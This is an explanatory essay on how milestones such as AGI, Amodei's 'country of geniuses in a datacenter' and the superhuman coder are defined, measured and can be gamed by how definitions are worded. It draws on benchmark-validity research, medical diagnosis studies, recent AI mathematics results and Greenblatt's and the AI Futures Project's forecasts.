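# Defining transformative AI milestones: how they are measured and how the definitions can be gamed

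## What makes a definition of an AI milestone measurable?

An AI milestone is a level of ability, or of effect on the world, that people expect AI systems to reach and want to recognise when they do. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which refers to broadly human-level AI but has several incompatible definitions. Another is what Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls powerful AI and sums up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Forecasters put dates on such milestones, companies plan around them, and some contracts and safety policies take effect when one is reached. All of these uses require a way to tell that a milestone has been reached, which a name or slogan doesn't provide.

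The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also depends on employers adopting the machines, was 2116. Framing the same definition differently can shift the answers by a further 10 to 15 years. Clearer definitions would let forecasters know whether they disagree about the same event, but would not end the disagreement, since the report also finds that people with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same data.

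### From a vague concept to a procedure

An operational definition names the procedure and the result by which anyone can check whether a system meets it. The idea goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist whose laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces how this problem led him to argue in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means "nothing more than a set of operations". Strictly, then, length measured with a ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are two concepts. Bridgman let scientists use one name for both as long as the two procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be applied.

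A definition of "human-level at mathematics" based on exam questions and one based on published proofs describe two milestones until someone shows that the measures agree.

Taken literally, though, the doctrine makes it impossible to criticize a test. If a concept is nothing more than the method used to measure it, the method is valid by convention. A company could define AGI as a passing score on some exam, and nobody could object that the exam misses something. The generation of psychologists after Bridgman kept operational definitions but treated them as provisional tools that specify only part of a concept's meaning. This weaker reading is the useful one for defining AI milestones.

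The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the replacement to be exact, similar to the old concept in its intended uses, fruitful for further theory and, other things being equal, simple. He would accept less similarity to meet the other criteria. For example, everyday speech once counted whales as fish, but biologists excluded them because a narrower concept served research better. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a vague concept with an exact one is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that the original problem often came from loose wording.

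Strawson's worry applies more strongly to AI milestones than to whales. People who fund, fear or regulate AGI care about what they had in mind before anyone wrote a test for it, so a precise definition of something very different is of little use to them.

### The test and the ability it stands for

The target ability is the capability that a milestone is meant to mark, as distinct from the test used to measure it. Psychologists have long distinguished between the two. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses hunger as an example. An experimenter can measure hunger by the time since an animal last ate, but a theorist who defines hunger as a need in the body's tissues will not accept this measure as equivalent, because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent.

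Construct validity is the degree to which a test result is evidence for a claim about the target. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that together stand for some ability. GSM8K, for instance, tests multi-step mathematical reasoning with grade-school word problems and counts an answer as correct if it exactly matches the reference. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks and the articles describing them. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

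People can come to trust a test more than the judgement it was based on. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with touch. They came to trust it over touch because its readings were steadier, different observers agreed on them, and a theory of heat eventually explained why the mercury rose. The figures from Bean and colleagues suggest that few AI benchmarks have made much progress towards earning this kind of trust.

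A test can also become a worse measure of its target over time. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls became less and less effective.

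### Six parts of a definition, on one example

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, came close to testing whether AI beats human experts at diagnosis. It turned published hospital cases into an interactive exercise in which a doctor or an AI starts from two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, reached 80% accuracy and the doctors 19.9%. To get those numbers, the researchers had to specify six things, and any milestone definition has to specify the same six.

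| Part | What it settles | Choice in the diagnosis study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | What the AI has to do | 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* |
| Comparator | Whom the AI has to match or beat | 21 generalist physicians, each working alone |
| Threshold | What counts as success, and by what margin | At least 4 points out of 5 for a correct diagnosis |
| Test conditions | What information, tools and time each side has | Text only; no search engines for the doctors |
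| Quantity of AI labour | How many copies run, and for how long | One simulated panel, or several in parallel |
| Judge | Who decides whether an answer is right | An AI model with a rubric written by physicians |

The doctors worked under harsh conditions. Nori and colleagues barred search engines because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. Microsoft published a later version of the study in *Science* in October 2026, with a second group of doctors who could use reference works and the internet. *ШІ Microsoft перевершив лікарів у тестах на діагностику*, from the Ukrainian outlet PSM, reports that these doctors solved 36% of the cases, compared with 22% for doctors without such help and 83% for the AI. Ordinary tools cut the AI's lead from 61 percentage points to 47, which is still very large.

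The comparison doesn't show whether the AI beat experts. Specialists or medical teams usually handle cases this hard, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that neither was included. Nori and colleagues ask whether the AI should be compared with a single physician or a hospital-like team. The AI meets a definition that requires beating a generalist working alone, but we can't tell whether it meets one that requires beating the team that would normally take the case, because nobody ran that comparison.

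The AI still leads on a different set of tasks, but by less. On 325 records from emergency departments, PSM gives 80% for the AI and 47% for the doctors. Nori and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation of the journal cases, which is that none of the patients was healthy or had a benign condition. A tendency to find disease in healthy people would therefore not have lowered the AI's score.

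The threshold matters most when scores are close. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared several AI systems with physicians on primary-care cases, using a scale from 0 to 100. For the choice of initial treatment, Gemini scored 62.9 and the physicians 61.2, so Gemini beats the physicians if any lead counts, but not if the lead must be at least five points. It would meet the five-point requirement on the choice of diagnostic tests, where it scored 72.1 and the physicians 66.9. The time horizon, a widely used measure, also depends on a threshold. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Requiring a higher success rate gives the same model a shorter horizon.

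Test conditions on the AI's side include the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. MAI-DxO is a harness in which one model plays five doctors on a panel, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who watches the costs. According to Inc. Russia, it raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the hard cases from 72% to almost 87%. With a pass mark of 80%, the same model would fail without the harness and pass with it. The older GPT-5 scored 78.9% with a short prompt, so the ranking of the two models also depends on whether GPT-5.5 uses the harness. The harness gave GPT-5.5 no gain on the emergency cases, so a gain on one set of cases may not carry over to another.

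The quantity of AI labour is easy to overlook because a second copy of a model costs so little. In the 2025 study, a single panel with no budget limit reached 81.9% accuracy. When Nori and colleagues ran several panels in parallel and had another panel choose among their answers, accuracy rose to 85.5%, and the estimated cost of medical tests rose from $4,735 to $7,184 per case. The human in this comparison was one doctor who spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case. If a definition doesn't specify the number of copies, several copies working together can be compared with one person. That may be fair if hospitals would actually use several copies, but the definition has to specify that this is allowed.

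Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to grade the answers, and o3 was also the model inside the best-performing version of MAI-DxO. They compared its grades with those of physicians on 112 diagnoses. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for the AI's answers and 0.87 for the humans'. In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought o3's grade was too strict, so there is little sign that it favored the AI's answers.

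The choice of judge can change what a test measures. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians compared lists of possible diagnoses by an AI system, CaBot, with lists by the expert who had discussed the case in the journal, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in only 26% of trials, worse than a coin toss, and rated the AI's text higher for quality, justification, citations and engagement. Although this test compared the AI with a real expert, a convincing write-up can earn high ratings even if it names the wrong disease.

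### False passes and false fails

A definition can go wrong in two ways. A false pass occurs when a system meets the definition but lacks the target ability. For example, an AI that solves the journal's puzzles but sends healthy patients for biopsies would be a false pass for "beats doctors at diagnosis". A false fail occurs when a system has the ability but doesn't meet the definition. If the judge had required the exact wording of the published diagnosis, "bacterial endocarditis" would have scored nothing where the reference was "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus", though a doctor might treat the patient identically. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the score.

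How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on how often systems without the ability pass too. Take a milestone that an observer thinks 10% likely to have arrived. The test detects the ability 90% of the time when it is there, and 20% of systems that lack it pass anyway. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the ability given a pass is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3.

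Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 have the ability and 90 of them pass. The other 900 lack it, and 180 of them pass. Only 90 of the 270 passes are genuine, so after a pass the ability is still more likely absent than present. A fail is far more informative, since it lowers the probability that the ability is present from 10% to about 1.4%.

For a milestone that most observers think has not yet arrived, closing off ways to pass without the ability improves a test more than making it more sensitive. In the same example, perfect detection with a 20% false-pass rate raises the chance that a passing system has the ability only from one third to about 36%. With detection unchanged, cutting the false-pass rate to 10% raises that chance to one half, and cutting it to 2% raises it to 83%.

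Adding a second test also helps if its errors are independent of the first test's, in which case passing both brings the probability to about 69%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes a related argument for combining many imperfect benchmarks, because separate measurements should improve the estimate of the underlying capability. However, errors that the tests share do not average out. If both tests draw on questions that the model saw in training, the second pass may add almost no evidence.

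Whether a false pass or a false fail is worse depends on what the milestone is for. In a forecast, they do similar damage because either one settles the question wrongly. In a company, a false pass can lead managers to reorganise work around an ability their systems lack, which usually does more harm than noticing a real advance some months late. In a contract, either error moves money or rights from one party to the other, so the parties have reason to prefer different errors. Safety commitments mostly use milestones to trigger precautions, so a false fail is worse because it leaves a dangerous ability without safeguards. A false pass is worse when passing lifts a restriction, as when a company may release a model once it has passed a safety test.

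## Can each part of "a country of geniuses in a datacentre" be measured?

Dario Amodei set out his definition of powerful AI in October 2024, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Fifteen months later Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated it in full. It describes an AI model with six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.
2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has, such as text, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access.
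3. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.
4. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

Anthropic (2025) used the same phrase with a less demanding definition in a March 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. That definition requires abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel laureates in most disciplines but leaves out copies, speed and cooperation. A single slow system that equalled the laureates could meet this definition but not Amodei's.

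The January 2026 essay repeats Amodei's older definition. Then, to convey the risks, it asks the reader to imagine a national security adviser facing 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate. This is a thought experiment, but a forecaster who mistakes it for the milestone is waiting for something much harder to reach than the definition requires.

| Text | Intellectual bar | Copies | Speed |
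|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's definition, October 2024 | "Smarter than" a laureate in most relevant fields | Millions | 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Anthropic's submission, March 2025 | "Matching or exceeding" laureates in most disciplines | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei's thought experiment, January 2026 | "Much more capable than any" laureate, statesman or technologist | 50 million | Ten actions for each human one |

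### Smarter than a Nobel laureate

Nobel Prizes reward particular discoveries or bodies of work, so winning one doesn't establish a level of intelligence that an AI could be measured against. Amodei names five fields: biology, writing, programming, mathematics and engineering. The last three have no Nobel Prize.

It is also unclear whether the AI has to beat laureates in their own fields. A prize-winning biologist may be a mediocre programmer, so an AI could program better than she does without being remarkable. Amodei's examples suggest that it does have to, since he expects the AI to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult codebases from scratch.

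To test the harder reading, an examiner could recruit people of prize-winning standard in each field and give them and the AI the same unpublished problems. Experts would judge the answers without knowing who had produced them. The examiner would have to fix the list of fields beforehand, because otherwise whoever claims the milestone can choose what counts as "most relevant fields". An AI that wins in mathematics, programming and engineering but loses in biology and writing has won most of Amodei's five fields, but only three of nine if the list also includes history, law, medicine and management.

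### Proving unsolved theorems

The strongest evidence comes from mathematics, where one of Amodei's own examples can be checked. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an unreleased model's proof about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can become infinite in a finite time. The proof shows that they can when an outside force pushes the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the official problem statement allows such a force.

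OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. The code compiles, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports a consensus among mathematicians that the proof is correct. The Clay institute has said the problem has "apparently been settled", but it considers a solution for its prize only after two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it.

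In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement it is given, so people also have to check that the statement matches the hypothesis. The organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its mathematics library certified both the statement and the proof within a day. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Clay had not decided whether to award the prize and that nobody had published a complete account of the proof for human readers.

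The evidence for OpenAI's largest release is weaker. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), it withdrew three a day later because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

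Nobody can calculate a success rate from this batch. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Any comparison with prize-winning mathematicians would need those failures, because people also look better when they report only their successes.

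A test based on Amodei's example would have to check that each problem is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He had relied on a website that listed them as open, but its owner, Thomas Bloom, used "open" to mean that he personally did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. Accepting the manager's claim would have meant wrongly recording a pass on such a test.

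A milder version of the problem arose in August 2026 with OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI initially said that none of the problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

Despite these cases, AI has met the example. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs would be enough even if all 722 manuscripts were wrong. But the example is only a small part of the definition, and a correct proof doesn't show that the model can write a good novel. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for AI, because a model can make thousands of flawed attempts and Lean will reject them all until one works. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, points out that medicine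 and materials science have nothing comparable.

Whether the mathematics shows that an AI is "smarter" than the best mathematicians depends partly on whether understanding counts. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper "doesn't teach us much" in its present form. The model would get full marks on a test that counts only correct proofs, but not on one that also requires an explanation other mathematicians can use.

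It also depends on separating intelligence from the amount of labour. OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of the model on the problem at once, while a laureate is one person. The same difficulty arises with the company's October result on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the model's proof of the first half of that Millennium problem. The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped formulate the problem, believes ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s, so on his account the obstacle was more a shortage of skilled labour than a missing idea.

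Labour can't explain all the results, though. OpenAI estimated that finding its ten August results cost about $2,000 in total at the prices it charges customers. The average result in the October batch took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. If these results hold up, a small amount of computation is sometimes enough to solve problems that specialists had left open.

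### Remote work, long tasks and physical tools

The clause on interfaces combines access with skill. It is easy to check whether an AI has a screen, a keyboard and an internet connection. But Amodei also requires it to do everything these tools allow better than "the most capable humans in the world", including ordering materials and watching videos, and nobody knows who the most capable humans are at a task like ordering materials. Anthropic required only the ability to navigate the interfaces, which a system that uses them poorly might have.

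A better measure would give the AI a random sample of real remote jobs, with the accounts and files an employee would get. Experienced professionals would do the same work for comparison. The mathematical results cover only a narrow part of this clause, since the agents worked with text and code.

In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post published in autumn 2025 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt observed that Amodei's clause on long tasks has two possible meanings. "Hours, days, or weeks" could be the time a skilled person would need or the time the AI spends working without help. The agents worked on Navier–Stokes for about 88 hours, or nearly four days, so measured by the AI's working time they reached "days" but not "weeks". Measured by the time a skilled person would need, they probably went well beyond weeks, since Alpöge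 and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year with the help of AI tools.

It is less clear how far the agents worked alone. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose the target after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. The effort then grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the Navier–Stokes paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. In the Riemann work, Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me".

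One success is also weak evidence of reliability. In September, OpenAI had its agents attempt all six open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. To test the clause, an evaluator would choose a set of long tasks in advance, state the required success rate and record every human intervention. Some tasks should have missing or contradictory instructions, because Amodei expects the AI to ask for clarification when necessary.

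The clause on physical tools is the easiest to satisfy without the ability it is meant to describe. It requires that the AI "can control" equipment but sets no standard for how well, and ordinary software has controlled factory robots for decades. A useful test would require the AI to design an experiment, run it remotely in a laboratory, notice when an instrument fails and produce a result that another laboratory can reproduce. The mathematical work involved no equipment, so it is not evidence of this ability.

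### How many copies, and how fast?

Amodei arrives at his figure of millions of copies by assuming that a company runs the finished model on the computers it used for training. The calculation needs four quantities. Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word.

copies = (computing speed of the cluster × usable share) / (computation per token × tokens per second per copy)

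Take a hypothetical cluster of one million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 20% of that speed usable. A model with 200 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers that it uses for each token) needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 4 × 10¹¹ per token. The cluster then produces

(10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.2) / (4 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁸ tokens a second.

This is enough for 10 million copies at 50 tokens a second, or one million at 500. All the inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, and a larger model or a lower usable share would reduce the number of copies in proportion.

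Running more copies therefore leaves less computing power for running each one faster. If speed and numbers are interchangeable, one million copies at 10 times human speed supply as much labour as 10 million people. At 100 times human speed, they supply as much as 100 million people and need ten times the computing power. Amodei's thought experiment has 50 million people who each take ten actions for every one an ordinary person takes, which is equivalent to 500 million people, so the same phrase can describe amounts of labour that differ by a factor of 50.

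The Navier–Stokes run gives a rough idea of how fast current agents work. OpenAI reported about 130 billion output tokens. Spread over 10,000 agents and 88 hours, this is

130,000,000,000 / (10,000 × 88 × 3,600) ≈ 41 tokens a second per agent.

The true rate was higher if fewer than 10,000 agents were running for part of the time. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces a little over three tokens a second, so each agent wrote about 12 times as fast as people talk. That falls just within Amodei's range, but writing speed is a poor measure of working speed because many of the tokens may have gone into dead ends. By elapsed time, the agents were about 100 times as fast, taking 88 hours rather than a year, but that compares 10,000 agents with two people working on a related problem. A fair measure would compare one copy of the model with one person on the same task, at the same quality.

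Ten thousand agents are also only 1% of a million. NPR estimates that the run would have cost about $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices, or roughly $7 to $11 per agent per hour. A million agents working for the same 88 hours would cost $600 million to $1 billion. These prices don't show whether any company has enough chips to run that many copies at once. To check the clause, an auditor would need to see the cluster and measure how many copies it can run.

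The auditor would also have to test intelligence, speed and headcount with the same settings. Models usually do better when they have more time to think or when many copies attempt the same problem. A company could pass the intelligence test with a slow and expensive configuration, then count how many copies of a fast and cheap one its cluster can run. Each part of the claim would be true, but no single configuration would have all three properties. If it takes 10,000 agents working together to outdo the best mathematicians, a million agents would count as 100 geniuses rather than a million.

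### What a million copies add

Copies of one model share its training, so they are likely to share some of its mistakes. Suppose that n copies each estimate the same quantity and that someone averages their answers. If the errors are equally large and any two of them have a correlation of r, the average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With a million copies and a correlation of only 0.01, this is

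1,000,000 / (1 + 999,999 × 0.01) ≈ 100.

If the correlation r is 0.01, a million copies are equivalent to about 100 independent judges. Ten thousand copies are already equivalent to 99, so the other 990,000 add only about one more. However many copies there are, the equivalent number of independent judges can't exceed 1/r, which is 10 for a correlation of 0.1 and 1,000 for a correlation of 0.001. The value of 0.01 is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement of any model.

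The formula applies to pooled judgement, such as averaging every copy's answer on whether a drug is safe, but not to divided labour. A million copies that each write a different part of a program, or try a different route to a proof, can do a million pieces of work even if they share the same blind spots. An automatic checker such as Lean also helps, because it can reject a mistake that every copy makes.

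Amodei's last clause covers both kinds of collaboration, so it needs more than one test. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each, but that doesn't show that the messages helped. To check, a tester could give two groups of agents the same problem and the same number of tokens, let only one group communicate, and compare the results. For pooled judgement, the tester would measure how often the copies make the same mistake.

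### Greenblatt's three tests

Greenblatt took a different route in the Redwood Research post. He left the clauses largely aside and asked what work a system of this kind could take over, which combines skill, working time and number of copies in one result. He inferred that powerful AI would be able to do three things:

- **AI research.** It could fully, or almost fully, automate AI research and development, with progress at least about as fast as it would be with human labour.
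- **Other science.** In most relevant fields, it could do almost all the research work that people can do remotely, at any given company or laboratory, once it had enough background information. It need not have the computing power to do so everywhere at once.
- **Office work.** It could automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. There would be enough copies to take over a substantial share of such work in the United States at one time, which he tentatively put at more than 25%.

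All three tests concern what the AI could do if its owners used it for that purpose and regulation allowed it, so AI wouldn't fail them just because employers were slow to adopt it. Greenblatt would consider Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 clearly false if AI systems obviously couldn't pass any of the three by the start of July 2027. He thought the first test would be the easiest to settle, at least for employees of AI companies.

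This is a large improvement on "smarter than a Nobel laureate", because whether a laboratory still needs its researchers is a yes-or-no question. "Almost fully", "most relevant fields" and "obviously" are still vague. Under the rule, the prediction would also be neither clearly false nor fully correct if AI had automated AI research by July 2027 but not office work. And the tests omit some of what Amodei described, such as writing good novels and controlling laboratory equipment.

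Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because, in autumn 2025, trends in the length of software tasks that AI could complete pointed to a later date. He also doubted that automated coding would speed up everything else as much as people expect. He estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. He had some sympathy for the opposing argument that, since AI could barely work as an independent programmer 18 months earlier, another 18 months might be enough to automate the job.

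He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. If so, the arrival of powerful AI in time would be stronger evidence for Anthropic's forecast than a miss would be for his. A miss would be 94% likely on his forecast and 50% likely on Anthropic's, which favours his by less than two to one. Arrival in time would be 6% likely on his forecast and 50% likely on Anthropic's, which favours Anthropic's by more than eight to one.

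### The stages before early 2027

Greenblatt also worked out what should happen before July 2027 if the prediction were right, so that it could be checked sooner. Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so he took the timeline of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and compressed it to match Anthropic's date. The stages are his reconstruction, and the post does not report Anthropic endorsing them.

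| Date | What AI can do inside an AI company | Speed of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Starting point | About 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day; people write very little code by hand | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Usually completes tasks that take many months | About 5 times |
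| December 2026 | Fully or almost fully automates research engineering | People no longer needed for most of it |
| February 2027 | Fully or almost fully automates AI research | People no longer needed for most of it |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | |

Part of the March 2026 stage had arrived by January, when Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. This fits the description of engineers who write little code by hand, but it doesn't show that they were working 1.8 times as fast, because the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the time it saves. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic employees reported a speed-up of only 20% to 40% in 2025, although AI was already writing a fairly large fraction of their code.

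On this timeline, around October or November 2026, AI would usually complete enormous software projects from scratch when the results are easy to check. One such project would be rewriting the Rust compiler in another language with the same performance. The Riemann proof is similar in some ways, since it consists of 17 million lines of code and a computer can check all of them. But a mathematician steered the work, and Alpöge admitted that the code "is full of garbage" even though it compiles. A compiler with that much waste might not match the original's performance.

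Proofs are weak evidence about the September and December stages, which concern ordinary engineering inside AI companies. A theorem is stated exactly and its proof can be checked automatically, while a company's engineers also deal with unclear requirements and old code that few people understand. Testing these stages would require a random sample of the companies' own tasks, which outsiders can't draw.

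Greenblatt himself expected slower progress. He thought December 2026 would look much like the March 2026 stage, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast and AI typically completing tasks that take nearly a day. By the estimate he gave in advance, he would have raised his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to only about 15% if AI had met the June 2026 stage on time.

Anthropic's statements about when powerful AI will arrive differ in strength, so a missed date could refute some of them and not others. The firmest is on the company's website, where Anthropic wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and attributed this to Amodei's 2024 essay. Greenblatt found that the essay says only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The web page introduces a submission in which Anthropic wrote, more cautiously, that such systems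 "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But the submission also states that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but might also be considerably further off. He saw "a decent chance" that it would arrive within that time and a very strong chance that it would arrive within the next few years. Early 2027 is now the near end of his one-to-two-year range, which runs to January 2028. If AI fails all three of Greenblatt's tests in July 2027, the sentence on Anthropic's website will have been wrong, but Amodei's later forecast could still come true.

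## When would an AI count as a superhuman coder or AI researcher?

Greenblatt took his stages from *AI 2027*, a scenario which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author. In it, AI takes over the coding in AI research first and the rest of the research soon afterwards. Progress then speeds up so much that AI is far better than people at every kind of intellectual work within about a year of the first step. The accompanying forecasts define each step in some detail.

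### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would have to complete coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

A hypothetical company with 200 research engineers and 500,000 chips would have to run 6,000 agents on 25,000 of those chips, and each agent would have to finish in a day what takes the company's best engineer 30 days.

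The 5% limit rules out an AI that codes very well but uses up the chips the company needs for experiments and training. The required number of agents rules out a single excellent system that is too expensive to copy. Speed means how quickly the agents finish tasks, so a model that writes code quickly but then spends days fixing it doesn't qualify. The agents must also cover every field in which the company's researchers have expertise, so a specialist doesn't qualify either. The definition doesn't require them to decide which experiments are worth running, though Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to do this at least as well as the median researcher at a leading company.

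The words "on average" leave a gap. An AI could do nine out of ten equally long tasks 100 times as fast as the best engineer but take ten times as long as the engineer on the tenth. The average of its speeds would be about 90 times the engineer's, so it would pass. Yet it would need slightly more time than the engineer to finish all ten tasks, because the tenth would take up nearly all of its time. Comparing the total time for a fixed set of tasks would close this gap.

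A company can also get closer to the milestone without improving its AI. If it buys more chips, 5% of its compute will run more agents. If it lays off half its research engineers, it needs only half as many agents. The companion *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses a slightly different headcount, 30 times the number of human researchers. In a company with many researchers who aren't engineers, the same system could meet one version of the definition but not the other.

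### The higher steps

The project revised the later milestones in December 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

| Milestone | Definition in April 2025 | Definition in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the job of the best human AI researcher, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents | Chooses experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers, on 1% of the company's compute, and can also automate all coding |
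| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is further above the best researcher than the best is above the median, by a factor of two | Same factor, measured in standard deviations |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Not included | At least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceeds the best professional by twice the gap between the best and the median, at every cognitive task | Same factor, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

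Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated how many weeks of progress in AI software without AI's help would equal one week with it at each step: 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence. The first figure is low because only coding gets faster. They guess that coding would speed up about a hundredfold, but people would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and agree on what to try next.

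The superintelligent researcher has a clear definition but no human comparator. In a company with 1,000 researchers, the best one is at about the 99.9th percentile, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The AI has to be another 6.2 above that, or 9.3 above the median. On a normal distribution, about one person in 10²⁰ is that high, so finding one would take roughly a billion times as many people as have ever lived. In a footnote, the project suggests imagining researchers sampled from parallel Earths. These imagined researchers are good enough for a mathematical model, but an examiner can't test an AI against them.

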